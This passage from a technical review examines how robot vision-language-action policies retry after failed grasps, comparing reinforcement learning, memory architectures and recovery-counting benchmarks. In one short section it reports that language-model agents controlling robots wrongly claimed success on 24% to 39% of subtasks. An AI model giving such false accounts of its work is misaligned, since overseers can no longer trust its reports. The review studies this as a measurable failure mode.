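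Xu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy with PPO, using touch and physics data available only in simulation. The reward depended on how high the robot lifted the object, with a bonus for holding it at least 18 centimetres up for more than two seconds. They gave no reward specifically for regrasping and no demonstrations of it. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher from inputs available to a real robot, using a procedure like DAgger.

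In this experiment, an attempt begins when a finger touches the object and ends when no finger has touched it for 0.3 seconds. The robot has 20 seconds and gets no reset after a failed grasp. On unfamiliar objects, 14.1% of the teacher's successes and 19.4% of the student's came on a second or later attempt. For the three earlier systems in the comparison that had an arm, the share was at most 0.8%.

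These percentages are shares of successful episodes. Combined with the overall success rates, they give the proportion of episodes without a first-attempt success that still ended in success:

| Policy | Overall success | Successes after the first attempt | Later success if the first attempt didn't succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.1% | 14.1% | 62% |
| Student | 88.1% | 19.4% | 59% |
| RobustDexGrasp, the most successful of the three earlier systems | 61.8% | 0.8% | 1% |

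The last column is a conservative estimate of the recovery rate, because it includes episodes that the robot could no longer save. By this estimate, both policies recovered from about 60% of their failed first attempts, so the student was not better at retrying. Its share of late successes was larger because it failed more often on its first attempt.

This is the clearest evidence here that a reward for success can produce effective retries. But reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the difference from the earlier systems, because they also used it. Some of the difference may come from the test, since Xu and colleagues let the earlier systems keep their own starting positions and rules for ending an episode. When the hand wasn't mounted on an arm, 6 to 7% of two earlier systems' successes came after the first attempt, compared with 12.3% for the new teacher.

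The choice of starting states probably also matters. Xu and colleagues began training with the hand close to a workable grasp, then gradually opened the fingers, moved the hand away and shifted the object. They kept some of the earlier starting states in later training. After a failed grasp, the hand is often close to the object in an unusual pose, much like one of these starting states, so the policy has already practised grasping from similar states. Zhao and colleagues use the same principle when they displace the arm.

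A version trained without starts near a grasp succeeded 9.7% of the time on unfamiliar objects, even with extra rewards to guide the hand and the same number of training steps. The extra rewards therefore weren't enough to teach good grasping from distant starts, let alone regrasping. Instead of the demonstrations that other methods use, this work used 9,036 robot and object configurations derived from an existing collection of grasps.

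The counts don't distinguish identical retries from adapted ones. Xu and colleagues show real-world sequences in which the hand changes its wrist angle, finger positions or approach after an unsuccessful contact. These sequences are consistent with adaptation, but a few selected examples can't show how common it is. The definition of an attempt is also broad, since a finger that brushes the object and moves away for half a second counts as a failed first attempt.

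### New behaviour or stronger habits

A reward can make an existing response to failure more common or lead to a strategy absent from the demonstrations. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) gives the best-known example of a new strategy in a VLA policy. In one simulated task, the robot has to put a can next to a pot. Every demonstration shows it grasping the can, moving it and setting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can to the pot instead. The paper calls this shortcut "pushcut" and reports similar pushing in a task where the robot places one object beside another.

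The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a successful push earned the same reward as a successful grasp. The policy, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, also sampled its movements with extra randomness during training. The pushing strategy did not appear in the demonstrations, but the policy must have had some chance of producing the individual movements, since training can only reinforce movements that the robot has tried.

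Another experiment in *SimpleVLA-RL* shows how much this starting point matters. Across five tasks, a model trained without task-specific demonstrations succeeded 0% of the time, both before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised average success from 7.3% to 25.4% for a model trained with 100 demonstrations, and from 28.2% to 50.4% for one trained with 1,000.

The same limit applies to retries. Suppose a policy goes back for the cup after 1% of misses, and half of those retries succeed. If training compares groups of eight runs and the first grasp misses in every run, only about 4% of the groups contain a successful retry. If the policy goes back after 20% of misses, about 57% do. Corrections and staged misses can therefore greatly speed up reinforcement learning by making retries common enough to reward. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP relies on the policy's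 randomness and human interventions to find new solutions.

Whether reinforcement learning creates a behaviour or strengthens an existing one depends partly on how much of the behaviour is considered at once. The sequence of reopening the gripper, moving back and grasping lower may be new, even if the policy could already produce each movement. To show that a retry was new, researchers would have to sample many of the policy's responses to the same miss before reinforcement learning and find no retries among them. None of the papers on these VLA experiments reports such a test.

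Pushcut also shows that reinforcement learning can make a retry unnecessary, because a robot that pushes the can doesn't have to grasp it. In a real-world test from *SimpleVLA-RL*, a bottle fell over unless the arm was well aligned on its first attempt. Training in simulation raised the success rate over 50 trials from 0% to 14%, almost certainly by improving first attempts.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning lets policies explore beyond the demonstrations and learn to correct themselves. It finds that policies trained this way generalise better than cloned ones in carrying out movements and understanding instructions, but about equally well when the visual scene changes. The better generalisation in movement could come from more retrying, but it could equally come from more accurate first attempts.

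It is also uncertain how well this kind of exploration works outside simulation. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that SimpleVLA-RL performed poorly at folding a shirt and that its training was sometimes unstable. It adds that SimpleVLA-RL doesn't officially support flow-matching policies, so the test may not be fair.

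### Can a reward for speed discourage careful retries?

A robot may have to choose between a quick retry and a careful one. Suppose a quick grasp takes 10 seconds and succeeds half the time, while a careful grasp takes 20 seconds and succeeds 80% of the time. If the robot can keep trying until it succeeds, it needs 20 seconds on average with quick grasps and 25 with careful ones. A time penalty then favours the quick grasp, even though it misses more often.

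If the robot has only one more attempt, the penalty for failure matters more. With a penalty of 100, the careful grasp has an expected return of −40 and the quick grasp −60. The quick grasp is better only if the penalty is below about 33. A speed reward is therefore most likely to discourage care when the penalty for failure is small or the robot can try again many times.

RECAP's large failure penalty should favor slow retries that prevent a failure, but the effect depends on how often the policy fails, because the labels compare each movement with what usually happens from the same situation. While failures are common, the predicted value after a miss is low, so a slow recovery can still get a positive label. Once most runs succeed, the average includes fewer failures, and a slow recovery may get a negative label because other recoveries are faster. The results for T-shirts and shorts are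 consistent with this shift from success to speed, since the first round of training raised success above 90% and the second mainly raised throughput.

RECAP did not necessarily suppress useful retries. Throughput and success rose overall, and most failures in box assembly happened because time ran out. A time penalty could even increase the number of retries that fit into an episode, because faster movements leave more time for another attempt.

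Shorter runs are also ambiguous. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) started training with ten demonstrations and raised average success from 70% to 93%. The PPO-trained policy also had shorter runs than the cloned one, and the paper suggests that it may have found better strategies than the demonstrations. The policy may have missed less often, recovered faster or given up slow corrections that were rarely needed. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the number of misses, the share followed by a retry, and the time and success rate of each retry.

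## Experiments that compare policies with and without a record of past attempts

Corrections, manufactured failures and rewards change how a policy tends to act, but they don't give it a record of what it has already tried in the current episode. That information should matter most when a grasp fails for a reason the cameras can't show. Experimenters can measure its value by training one policy with a record of the recent past and another without, then comparing what the two do after a failure.

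### The same corrections with and without memory

Torne and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned two versions of π0.6 on the same human corrections: the ordinary memoryless policy and one with their memory system, MEM, which keeps a written and a visual record.

A high-level part of the model maintains the written record. It receives the current images oₜ, the task g and a short summary m of the episode so far. It returns the next subtask l, such as "pick up the bowl", and an updated summary m′. A low-level part then turns the subtask and a short history of images and joint readings into an action chunk A. In simplified form:

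(l, m′) = high(oₜ, m, g)

A = low(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, l, g)

Torne and colleagues produced summaries for training by giving a language model the list of subtasks from each recording, each marked as a success or a failure. They asked it to keep only the information that later steps would need. For example, if the robot has put away three bowls of different colours, the summary can leave out the colours.

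The visual record covers a much shorter period. The policy received six images taken one second apart in pre-training, and up to 18 images covering 54 seconds in fine-tuning. The image encoder merges information from the earlier images into its representation of the current one, so the rest of the network processes no more image data than in a memoryless policy. A failed grasp can influence the next one through this record as long as the images still include it.

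In the first test, the robot had to pick up a chopstick and put it in a bin. Torne and colleagues collected corrections with the table at random heights in the upper half of its range, then tested both policies at the lowest height. A policy that copied a grasp height from the corrections would therefore close its gripper too high. To succeed, a policy had to learn a more general response, such as reaching lower after closing its gripper above the chopstick.

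In the second test, the robot had to open a fridge with no obvious sign of which side the hinge was on. The training data contained wrong pulls followed by correct ones. A run counted as a success if the robot opened the door within four grasps.

On both tasks, the policy with memory made much better use of the corrections. Recordings from Physical Intelligence show the memoryless robot repeating a failed chopstick grasp, while the robot with memory changes its grasp after the first failure and eventually succeeds. At the fridge, the robot with memory pulls one way and then the other. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Torne and colleagues ran only ten trials per policy and task. Eight successes in ten, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94% for the success rate.

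The limit of four grasps was meant to distinguish a deliberate change of strategy from repeated random choices, but it does this well only if a policy without memory strongly prefers one direction. A policy that pulled in its preferred direction 90% of the time would open only 34% of the doors that needed the other direction within four grasps (1 − 0.9⁴). A policy that pulled either way with equal probability would open 94% of doors (1 − 0.5⁴). The share of robots that switched direction on the second grasp would be a better measure.

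The two versions also differed in more than their access to the failed attempt. MEM's pre-training used sequences of images and included video tasks such as captioning, which may have improved the policy in other ways. A stricter control would use the same trained network and remove only the failed attempt from its history. If the MEM policy then went back to repeating its grasp, the record would clearly be the reason it had changed its grasp before. The *ReViP* experiment isolated the influence of posture in a similar way, by setting the joint readings to zero.

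### What the record has to contain

More history doesn't always improve performance. Torne and colleagues compared their plain list of past subtasks with the written summary on two long tasks, fetching everything for a recipe and cleaning a kitchen. The policy did significantly worse with the list because of its repeated entries.

Their summary avoids this by leaving out failed attempts, but the robot can then lose track of them. If it pulls a fridge door the wrong way and then does something else for a minute, the failure may be in neither the summary nor the recent images. Yet one reason Torne and colleagues give for long-term memory is that it lets a robot know which subtask has repeatedly failed. The result for the plain list doesn't show that a record of failures is harmful in itself, because the list might have worked if more of the training recordings had contained repeated failures.

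The visual record was useful for more than changing a grasp. Without it, the robot sometimes couldn't tell how long it had been washing a plate or wiping a surface, and kept going indefinitely.

The timing of what a policy saves can matter as much as having a memory at all. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveArena*, built 35 simulated tasks in which a robot has to turn its head and torso to find objects. They trained versions of one policy that differed only in their memory, and tested each 50 times per task in scenes like those in training and 50 times with unfamiliar backgrounds and denser clutter:

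| Memory | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.1% |
| Up to 12 images, saved when the predicted subtask changes | 28.1% | 16.0% |
| Up to 12 images, saved after every action chunk | 63.0% | 47.6% |

Li and colleagues attribute the second version's poor results to updates that came at the wrong time or missed informative views. When retrying, the policy would also have no saved image of a missed grasp, because the miss doesn't complete the subtask and so wouldn't change a correct subtask prediction. Saving images at regular intervals avoids this because it doesn't require the policy to recognise an important event.

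A written record can also be wrong. In the radio task from *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a memory updated on the basis of the premature switch to placement would record a pickup that never happened, which could make the policy even more likely to continue instead of retrying.

The most useful record for a retry probably combines what the robot did with what happened next. *MemBodied* adds a fixed-size memory to π0 that holds both. After each action chunk, the policy stores a summary of the movements with the image that followed, and it uses this memory to generate the next chunk. In a version without the system's separate record of the initial scene, storing both gave 30% success on the battery task, compared with 24% for images alone and 22% for movements alone. With 50 runs per version, these gaps amount to three or four runs, so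 they only weakly support storing both.

### Batteries, blocks and cups

In the simulated battery task, a meter briefly shows whether both batteries are the right way round. Over 50 runs from the same starting scenes, memory raised overall success from 16% to 40%. Of the 30 remaining failures, 25 involved a dropped battery, which had little to do with memory.

The runs in which the robot inserted both batteries are more informative. The robot finished 20 of 23 of these runs with memory and 8 of 20 without it, and memory cut the typical number of further attempts from four to one. The difference in finished runs is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons).

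Two batteries with two orientations each allow four combinations, so a robot that guessed at random would find the right one within four attempts 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). The memoryless policy completed the task in only 40% of its runs. The number of attempts varied between runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the policy kept repeating certain combinations.

The result with memory is surprisingly good. After one failure, three combinations remain, and if they are equally likely, a policy that only avoids the failed one will choose correctly on its next attempt a third of the time. The meter may have shown more than whether the attempt failed, or some combinations may have been correct more often than others. Either would mean that the policy learned something more specific than "don't repeat what failed".

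A task that required a longer search was harder. The robot arranges three coloured blocks and presses a button to test their order, and an arrangement looks the same before and after the test. The policy with memory pressed the button after 35 of 38 completed arrangements, compared with 14 of 40 for the memoryless policy, which sometimes took apart an arrangement it had never tested. But after an order failed the test, the policy with memory built and tested a new one in only 10 of 28 runs. In the others, it failed to rearrange the blocks or tested the same order again. *MemBodied* found no difference between the two policies in these later errors, so memory helped more with the next decision than with keeping track of several failures.

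*RecallFlow* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task called No Repeat, in which the robot must touch each of three identical cups exactly once. Touching a cup leaves no visible trace, so the robot has to keep track of which cups it has already touched.

Their method changes the noise from which the policy generates its movements. Policies such as π0 start each chunk from pure noise. RecallFlow draws its starting point from a mixture:

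p₀ = w₀ · N(0, I) + w₁ · N(μ₁, σ₁²) + … + w₄ · N(μ₄, σ₄²)

The first term is ordinary noise. Each of the others has a spread σ and is centred on a possible chunk μ, which the network computes from its memory and the current images. The weights w sum to one and give the probability that the policy starts from each term. If the robot has touched the left and middle cups, most of the weight should go to movements towards the right one.

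In simulation, RecallFlow succeeded in 97.0% of runs, while the same policy without memory succeeded in 13.3%. Choosing at random and moving perfectly would succeed in 22.2%. With four cups, the success rate fell to 64.7% with memory and 2.3% without it. On a real robot, the policy with memory succeeded in 17 of 24 trials, and the one without memory never succeeded. The operator didn't know which policy was running.

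Most of this benefit came from the record, not from the unusual starting noise. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the same memory as an ordinary input, the policy still succeeded in 92.0% of the simulated three-cup runs. A different policy that received images from the past 120 time steps reached 70.7% in simulation. It succeeded in 14 of 24 real trials, and the gap between 14 and 17 successes could easily be due to chance.

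Zhang and colleagues also examined individual choices, which gives better evidence than success rates alone. At 15 points where the robot had to choose the next cup, 99.6% of RecallFlow's starting samples headed towards a cup the robot hadn't touched. A policy that avoided touched cups by luck would not do so this consistently. An equivalent test for retries would compare the grasps a policy samples before and after the same miss.

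However, No Repeat doesn't involve failed attempts. Each touch succeeds, and the robot only has to avoid repeating it. After a missed grasp, a robot must also recognise that the grasp failed and work out what to change. RecallFlow is a single-task policy that receives no written instruction, and Zhang and colleagues leave multi-task policies for future work.

*ActiveArena* shows similar repetition in a VLA policy. Li and colleagues ran π0.5 and MemER, a policy with memory, from matching scenes. When the task was to arrange blocks by size, π0.5 kept handling the medium block after placing it, while MemER moved on to the small one. In another task, π0.5 repeatedly inspected the hidden side of an object without using what it found to choose the right target. These examples illustrate how a policy without memory can loop even when each step succeeds. But they are individual cases, and MemER also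 adds a separate planning model on top of π0.5, so the versions that differ only in memory are much better evidence of memory's effect.

### A simulation without images

Liu and colleagues, who proved the failure-blind ceiling, also tested a memory for events such as failed attempts. Their method, critic-gated event memory, uses an estimate of the chance of success to help decide which events to store. They tested it in a tabular simulation, which uses a list of possible states and outcomes instead of a simulated robot and cameras. Success over ten steps was 88.0% with the full memory and 1.7% without records of failure.

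The second figure is roughly (2/3)¹⁰, or 0.017, which is what the proof would give if the default strategy were right two thirds of the time at each step. The simulation therefore serves as a check that a record of failures can remove the ceiling under conditions like those in the proof. It can also show how quickly a modest disadvantage at each step compounds over a long task.

The proof can't show whether a VLA policy would recognise a failed grasp from its images, or how often real failures leave the image unchanged. It also makes responding to failure much easier, because a policy that remembers that A failed only has to choose B. A robot that has missed a chopstick has to choose a new height from a continuous range, and the record may not show how far to move.

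### Changing the policy between attempts

A failure can also affect the next attempt without entering the policy's input. *FAR* (2026) updates the policy itself between attempts and adds small disturbances to its actions. With either change, the robot can respond to the same image with a different movement, which a deterministic memoryless policy can't do.

The update can use information from the failed attempt, for example by making the same grasp less likely, whereas a random disturbance only widens the range of movements, much like drawing more varied noise. A disturbance may be enough when the gripper has missed by a few millimetres, but it is unlikely to turn a pull into a push. Either part could produce a gain over simply trying again, so a version with disturbances alone is an important control. If someone restores the scene between attempts, a gain shows that the policy has learned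 from failure but not that it can recover within an episode.

An update that helps with one slippery cup could also make the policy worse at grasping the next, unless the developers undo it. *MemBodied* found a related problem. When its policy kept its memory from one episode to the next, average success over five tasks fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and success on the battery task from 40% to 24%. The policy had always started training episodes with an empty memory, so the test doesn't rule out useful learning across episodes.

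### How often ordinary failures need memory

The experimenters chose these tasks because a single image isn't enough to solve them. In another of Torne and colleagues' tests, a person hides an object in one of four drawers, and a policy without memory has to guess, with a 25% chance of success. Large gains on such tasks show that the memory works, but they are weak evidence of how often a robot would need it in an ordinary kitchen.

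Two of the papers also tested tasks in which the current image contains the information the policy needs. The LIBERO results below are from *MemBodied*, which used published figures for memoryless π0. The other results are from Zhang and colleagues, who tested Square, a simulated task from the RoboMimic benchmark.

| Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, varied layouts | 96.8% | 96.2% |
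| LIBERO, varied objects | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO, varied goals | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| Square, skilled demonstrators | 97.0% | 94.0% |
| Square, several demonstrators | 75.3% | 84.0% |

Memory made little difference where the memoryless policy already succeeded nearly every time. The two clear gains came on the tests with the most room for improvement. Neither paper counted failed attempts on these tasks, so the gains might reflect better retries, better tracking of progress, or smoother movement. Simply adding more past images can also hurt performance. On Square, a policy with a long image history averaged 77.5%, compared with 85.7% for a similar policy without it, a loss consistent with research on causal confusion.

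These averages could hide a large benefit in a few runs. Let f be the share of runs in which a step fails, and let h be the share of those runs that the robot could save only with a record of the failure. Better retries through memory can then raise overall success by at most

f × h

If a step fails in 30% of runs and the policy needs a record of past attempts to recover in a fifth of those, the record can raise the success rate by at most 6 percentage points. Memory could therefore determine whether the policy recovers in those runs and still barely change a benchmark average.

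None of these experiments measures h, but some earlier results suggest that a policy can recover from many failures without memory. In Peng and colleagues' suction tests, a controller that sent the robot back for another try added 6.2 points, even though the policy had no record of the first attempt. RaC's policy also had no memory and still hung up most of the shirts. But the same strategy can fail many times in a row when the fabric under a suction cup is porous or the table is at an unfamiliar height.

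*ActiveArena* gives some indirect evidence on why policies still fail when they have a good memory. For the version that saved an image after every chunk, 91.5% of failed runs in familiar scenes ended with all the relevant objects in view. Li and colleagues interpret these failures as errors in decisions or control. They may be right, but an image can show all the relevant objects without showing why the last grasp failed.

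Experimenters could measure the effect of a record directly, using failures that a policy makes by itself on ordinary tasks. They could save each failed state in simulation and run the same policy from it many times, with and without its history. *Let It Be Simple* used a similar method to study joint readings. The difference in recovery would show how much the record helps, and the second attempts would show whether the policy used it to change strategy.

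### Whether memory is enough without corrections

Physical Intelligence says memory let the robot adapt its strategy at the table and the fridge. But both policies in that comparison had also trained on corrections for the same tasks. The experiment therefore shows that corrections are more useful to a policy with memory, but not that memory would have changed the robot's grasp without the corrections.

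Separating the effect of memory from the effect of corrections would take four policies: one with both, one with only memory, one with only corrections, and one with neither. Torne and colleagues report results for only the two with corrections. The other two would be hard to build from their model, because its pre-training data already included human corrections and recordings of earlier policies running.

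An experiment in *MemBodied* shows that giving a policy the information it needs to avoid repeating an attempt isn't enough to improve its success rate. When a memoryless π0 received a written list of the battery combinations it had already tried, its success rate fell from 16% to 0%. The policy had never trained with such lists and hadn't learned to use them to choose a different movement. The unfamiliar text may also have disrupted its ordinary behaviour.

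Training with history didn't always help either. Another version of π0 in *MemBodied* was trained on the current image and a few earlier ones. It succeeded in 4% of battery runs, compared with 16% for the memoryless policy. It did better at block ordering, succeeding in 26% of runs, while the memoryless policy never succeeded. The images were widely spaced, so they may have shown a finished arrangement of blocks but not the brief movement of a meter.

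The policies that did use their memory well had suitable training data. The No Repeat demonstrations always show the robot moving on to a cup it hasn't touched. The battery demonstrations probably show a new combination after a failed test, since the task is to keep trying until one works. In MEM, a person demonstrated the corrected grasp. The policies learned these behaviors by imitation, and memory let them choose the right one at the right moment.

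A miss would be harder to handle for a policy with memory that learned only from smooth successes, because its history would then contain a failed grasp, which no training history did. The plain list of subtasks had a similar problem, since it contained repeats that the demonstrations lacked. The policy might not respond to the failure, or might continue to the shelf as in the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach it to respond, because a reward for finishing would favour a new strategy whenever the history showed that the old one had failed. Torne and colleagues, *MemBodied* and Zhang and colleagues all relied on imitation, so their experiments do not test this.

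## Benchmarks that count recoveries from the robot's own mistakes

Most benchmarks report a success rate, which doesn't show whether the robot retried. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a real-robot test of seven policies, the testers score each 90-second run as 1 for success or 0 for failure. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) counts a run as successful if the robot completes every step within three minutes, and stops it early after three subtask failures in a row. Under either rule, a robot that grasps a cup on the first try gets the same score as one that misses twice and then grasps it.

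### What to count instead

Suppose two policies each run a grasping task 100 times and succeed in 80 runs. Policy A never retries. Policy B makes up to three attempts per run. It succeeds on the first attempt in 50 runs, the second in 20 and the third in 10, and misses all three in the other 20.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| First-attempt success | 80% | 50% |
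| Successes after the first attempt | 0 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| Attempts per success | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Runs recovered after a failed first attempt | 0 of 20 | 30 of 50 |
| Grasping time per success, at 10 seconds an attempt | 12.5 s | 22.5 s |

A is much better at grasping and B is much better at retrying, but the success rate doesn't show either difference. If A also recovered from 60% of its failed first attempts, it would succeed in 92 runs.

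The recovery rate depends on whether a benchmark counts runs or failed attempts. B recovers in 60% of the runs that begin with a miss. But only 40 of its 100 failed attempts come from runs that end in success, so counting by attempts gives a recovery rate of 40%.

Measures of time can also mislead. *VABAR* (2026), a benchmark for automation tasks, reports the simulated time from the start of a run until success, failure or timeout, so a policy that fails quickly can look efficient. Time per success avoids this problem because it also includes the time spent on failed runs.

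### The SO-101 benchmark

Yu and Qiu counted recoveries on the SO-101, a cheap arm with loose joints and limited repeatability. They tested three VLA policies (π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA) and ACT, an imitation-learning policy without vision-language pre-training. They fine-tuned each policy on the same demonstrations and ran every combination of policy and task 20 times, for 320 real episodes. The success rates were:

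| Task | π0.5 | Wall-X | ACT | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a pen from left to right | 95% | 95% | 75% | 70% |
| Put the pink block in a plate and remove the others | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Pack all the snacks into a box | 55% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Insert a pen into a holder | 65% | 80% | 50% | 45% |
| Average | 56.25% | 51.25% | 33.75% | 32.5% |

A recovery meant that the robot got back to a workable state after a failure and continued the task without help. The published recovery rates have two decimal places, but they come from few events. The 95% confidence intervals below follow from the counts and assume that the recovery opportunities were independent:

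| Policy | Recoveries | Recovery rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8 of 26 | 30.77% | 17–50% |
| Wall-X | 8 of 39 | 20.51% | 11–36% |
| ACT | 2 of 31 | 6.45% | 2–21% |
| SmolVLA | 1 of 31 | 3.23% | 1–16% |

In these counts, π0.5 and Wall-X together recovered 16 times in 65 opportunities, compared with 3 in 62 for ACT and SmolVLA, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The counts can't establish that π0.5 recovers more often than Wall-X, or ACT more often than SmolVLA. One more recovery would have put SmolVLA level with ACT.

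The number of opportunities is also questionable. Yu and Qiu define it as the total number of failure events during testing. ACT failed 53 of its 80 trials, so by that definition it should have had at least 53 opportunities, not 31. Yu and Qiu may have left out failures that the robot couldn't recover from, but they don't state such a rule. If every failed trial counts as a missed opportunity and all the recoveries came in successful trials, π0.5's rate falls to 8 of 43 (19%) and Wall-X's to 8 of 47 (17%), so π0.5's lead nearly disappears. ACT and SmolVLA stay far behind, at 2 of 55 and 1 of 55.

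Most of the difference came from packing snacks, where π0.5 recovered in 6 of 12 cases, Wall-X in 5 of 17, and ACT and SmolVLA in none of 33. Packing may suit a memoryless policy, because a snack left on the table stays in view and the robot can come back to it. In colour sorting, the four policies together recovered once in 39 opportunities.

Since all four policies learned the tasks from the same recordings, the differences in recovery probably come from their architecture, size or pre-training, but the benchmark can't separate the effects of these. SmolVLA also builds on vision-language pre-training and recovered no more often than ACT, so that kind of pre-training doesn't seem to be enough by itself to improve recovery.

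Yu and Qiu also labelled the failed trials:

| Share of failed trials with each label | π0.5 | Wall-X | ACT | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp instability | 91% | 100% | 94% | 93% |
| Repetition loop | 91% | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| State mismatch | 46% | 62% | 98% | 70% |
| Precision misalignment | 14% | 0% | 15% | 7% |

ACT's percentages add up to about 300%, so many of its failed trials must have several labels, although according to the text each has a single main failure mode. At least 48 of ACT's 53 failed trials had both a repetition loop and a state mismatch. A trial can have both if, for example, the robot closes its gripper on air several times and then carries nothing to the box. The table doesn't show which came first or how long either lasted. One of π0.5's failed trials has no label.

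Repetition loops appeared in 171 of the 181 failed trials, but they didn't necessarily cause the failures. A robot that can't complete a step may keep trying until time runs out, so the trial gets a loop label whatever the original problem was. The labels also leave out loops in trials that eventually succeeded. State mismatch varied more between policies and was rarest for π0.5. This fits the idea that a policy has to detect a miss before it can retry, though SmolVLA had fewer mismatches than ACT and didn't recover more often.

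### Attempt counts for language-model agents

Two benchmarks from late 2026 count retries in more detail, but they test general-purpose language models that control a robot directly. These models take camera images as input and output target positions for the gripper. They have no robot-specific fine-tuning and, unlike most VLA policies, keep a record of the episode. The results therefore don't carry over to VLA policies, but they show what a benchmark can measure.

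*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided 22 simulated tasks into subtasks and ran each task five times. With its best interface, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of subtasks within one try, 43% within two, and 50% after five or more. More than half of the gain came from the first retry. The percentages are of all subtasks, including those the agent never reached, so it succeeded on more than 34% of the first tries it made.

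They also separated imprecise movements from wrong strategies. After an imprecise movement, Astra's next try succeeded 33% of the time. Wrong strategies were harder to correct. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated a wrong approach on 76% of its retries and recovered only 2% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 recovered 26% of the time. These measurements come close to counting identical and adapted retries separately. Sol's results also suggest that a record of past attempts isn't enough for adaptation, because Sol had one too, although its software condensed long histories.

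The agents also stopped trying too early. They wrongly claimed success on 24% to 39% of the subtasks they attempted, an error much like state mismatch.

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had Astra state the purpose of each action, then used it as a critic to judge from images whether the action had achieved that purpose. Across 12 benchmarks, 49.8% of successful episodes contained at least one failed action. Of 12,163 failed actions, 57.7% led to a recovery by the end of the episode. If only the first failure in each episode counts, the rate is 76.2%. As with policy B, episodes with many failures lower the rate across all failed actions.

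The average also combines kinds of failure with very different recovery rates. Astra recovered from 63.7% of grasp failures but only 35.7% of alignment failures, such as a plug that ends up beside its socket. One benchmark supplied 9,923 of the failures, so it dominates the total. The critic's judgements matched human labels for 79% of outcomes in a test of 400 actions. Agreement rose above 90% under a more lenient test, in which the annotators reviewed the disagreements and accepted most of the critic's judgements.

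### A plain rerun as the baseline

A high recovery rate doesn't prove that a robot used any information from its failure, since a new noise sample may be enough. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, measured how often this happens in simulated tabletop tasks:

1. Each model ran 96 episodes with each of three random seeds. The seed fixes the noise from which the policy generates its movements.
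2. For each failed episode, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro received the video and a timeline from the simulator. It wrote a correction of one or two sentences, for example telling the robot to move the gripper further to the right before closing it.
3. The simulator returned to the starting state, and the model tried again with only a new seed. In separate reruns, the experimenters kept the original seed and added the correction to the instruction.
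4. As controls, they also tried a correction with its content reversed and a neutral sentence that asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed.

They tested 15 models: five public VLA policies and two newly trained versions of each. The public policies had 684 failed episodes:

| Rerun | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New seed only | 20.9% |
| Neutral sentence | 19.7% |
| Correction | 10.2% |
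| Reversed correction | 8.2% |

The plain rerun rescued 143 episodes, compared with 70 for the correction. All five public policies did better with the plain rerun, although the difference was statistically clear for only three.

Park and colleagues checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 correctly identified the cause of the failure, so bad advice is unlikely to explain this result. The choice of seed doesn't explain it either, since corrections with the new seed succeeded in only 10.8% of cases. Extra text alone did little harm to the public policies, as the test with the neutral sentence showed. The wording about how to move seems to have disrupted the policies instead of guiding them.

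Park and colleagues suspect that this is because robot datasets usually attach one instruction to a whole episode. A policy can then use language to identify the task without learning how words relate to particular movements. They trained new versions of the five policies with a separate description for each segment of an episode. These versions moved in the direction the correction specified in 84% of the analysed episodes. Control versions trained on the original instructions did so in 53%, and chance would give about 50%. But the corrections rescued only 12.1% of failed episodes, compared with 14.4% for plain reruns. Only one of the 15 models did better with corrections, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

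The success rate of a plain rerun also shows how much luck contributes to a policy's failures. If luck alone decided the outcome, reruns would succeed as often as first runs. π0 succeeded in 54% of first runs and 36% of reruns after a failure, so luck played a large part. For another policy, LangForce, the rates were 71% and 10%, which suggests most of its failures came from scenes it couldn't handle. The baseline therefore has to come from the same policy and the same failures as the method under test.

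Simply rerunning π0 on its failed episodes, without any diagnosis, rescued 36% of them. To show that a robot learned something from its failure, a system has to rescue more episodes than a plain rerun does. A new system that detected and diagnosed π0's failures but rescued only 30% of the episodes would fall short of this baseline.

Rerunning an episode from the start is only an approximate baseline for retries within the episode, because it returns the objects to their starting positions. A better control would restore the scene to just after the miss and let the unassisted policy continue with new noise. FSR-Bench already has suitable starting states, because every run in it begins just after a failure.

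Park and colleagues also tested advice during an episode from a vision-language model that watched the robot and could add a correction every eight steps. When the model intervened only after detecting a failure, average success fell by about one percentage point, within the margin of error. When it gave an instruction at every check, average success fell by 13 points for the general policies and 17 for two policies designed to follow instructions better.

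### One sentence from a person

A correction may work better if it changes the robot's movements directly instead of going through the policy's language input. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tested this with π0.5. A person watches a video of a failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns the sentence into a direction, a rough size and a time window. The software then adds a small bias to the policy's movements:

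a′ₜ = aₜ + δₜ

Here aₜ is the policy's own movement at time t, and δₜ is the bias. The bias rises from zero and returns to zero within the time window, and then the policy continues without it. The policy's weights don't change, and the same sentence is used for every failed run of a task.

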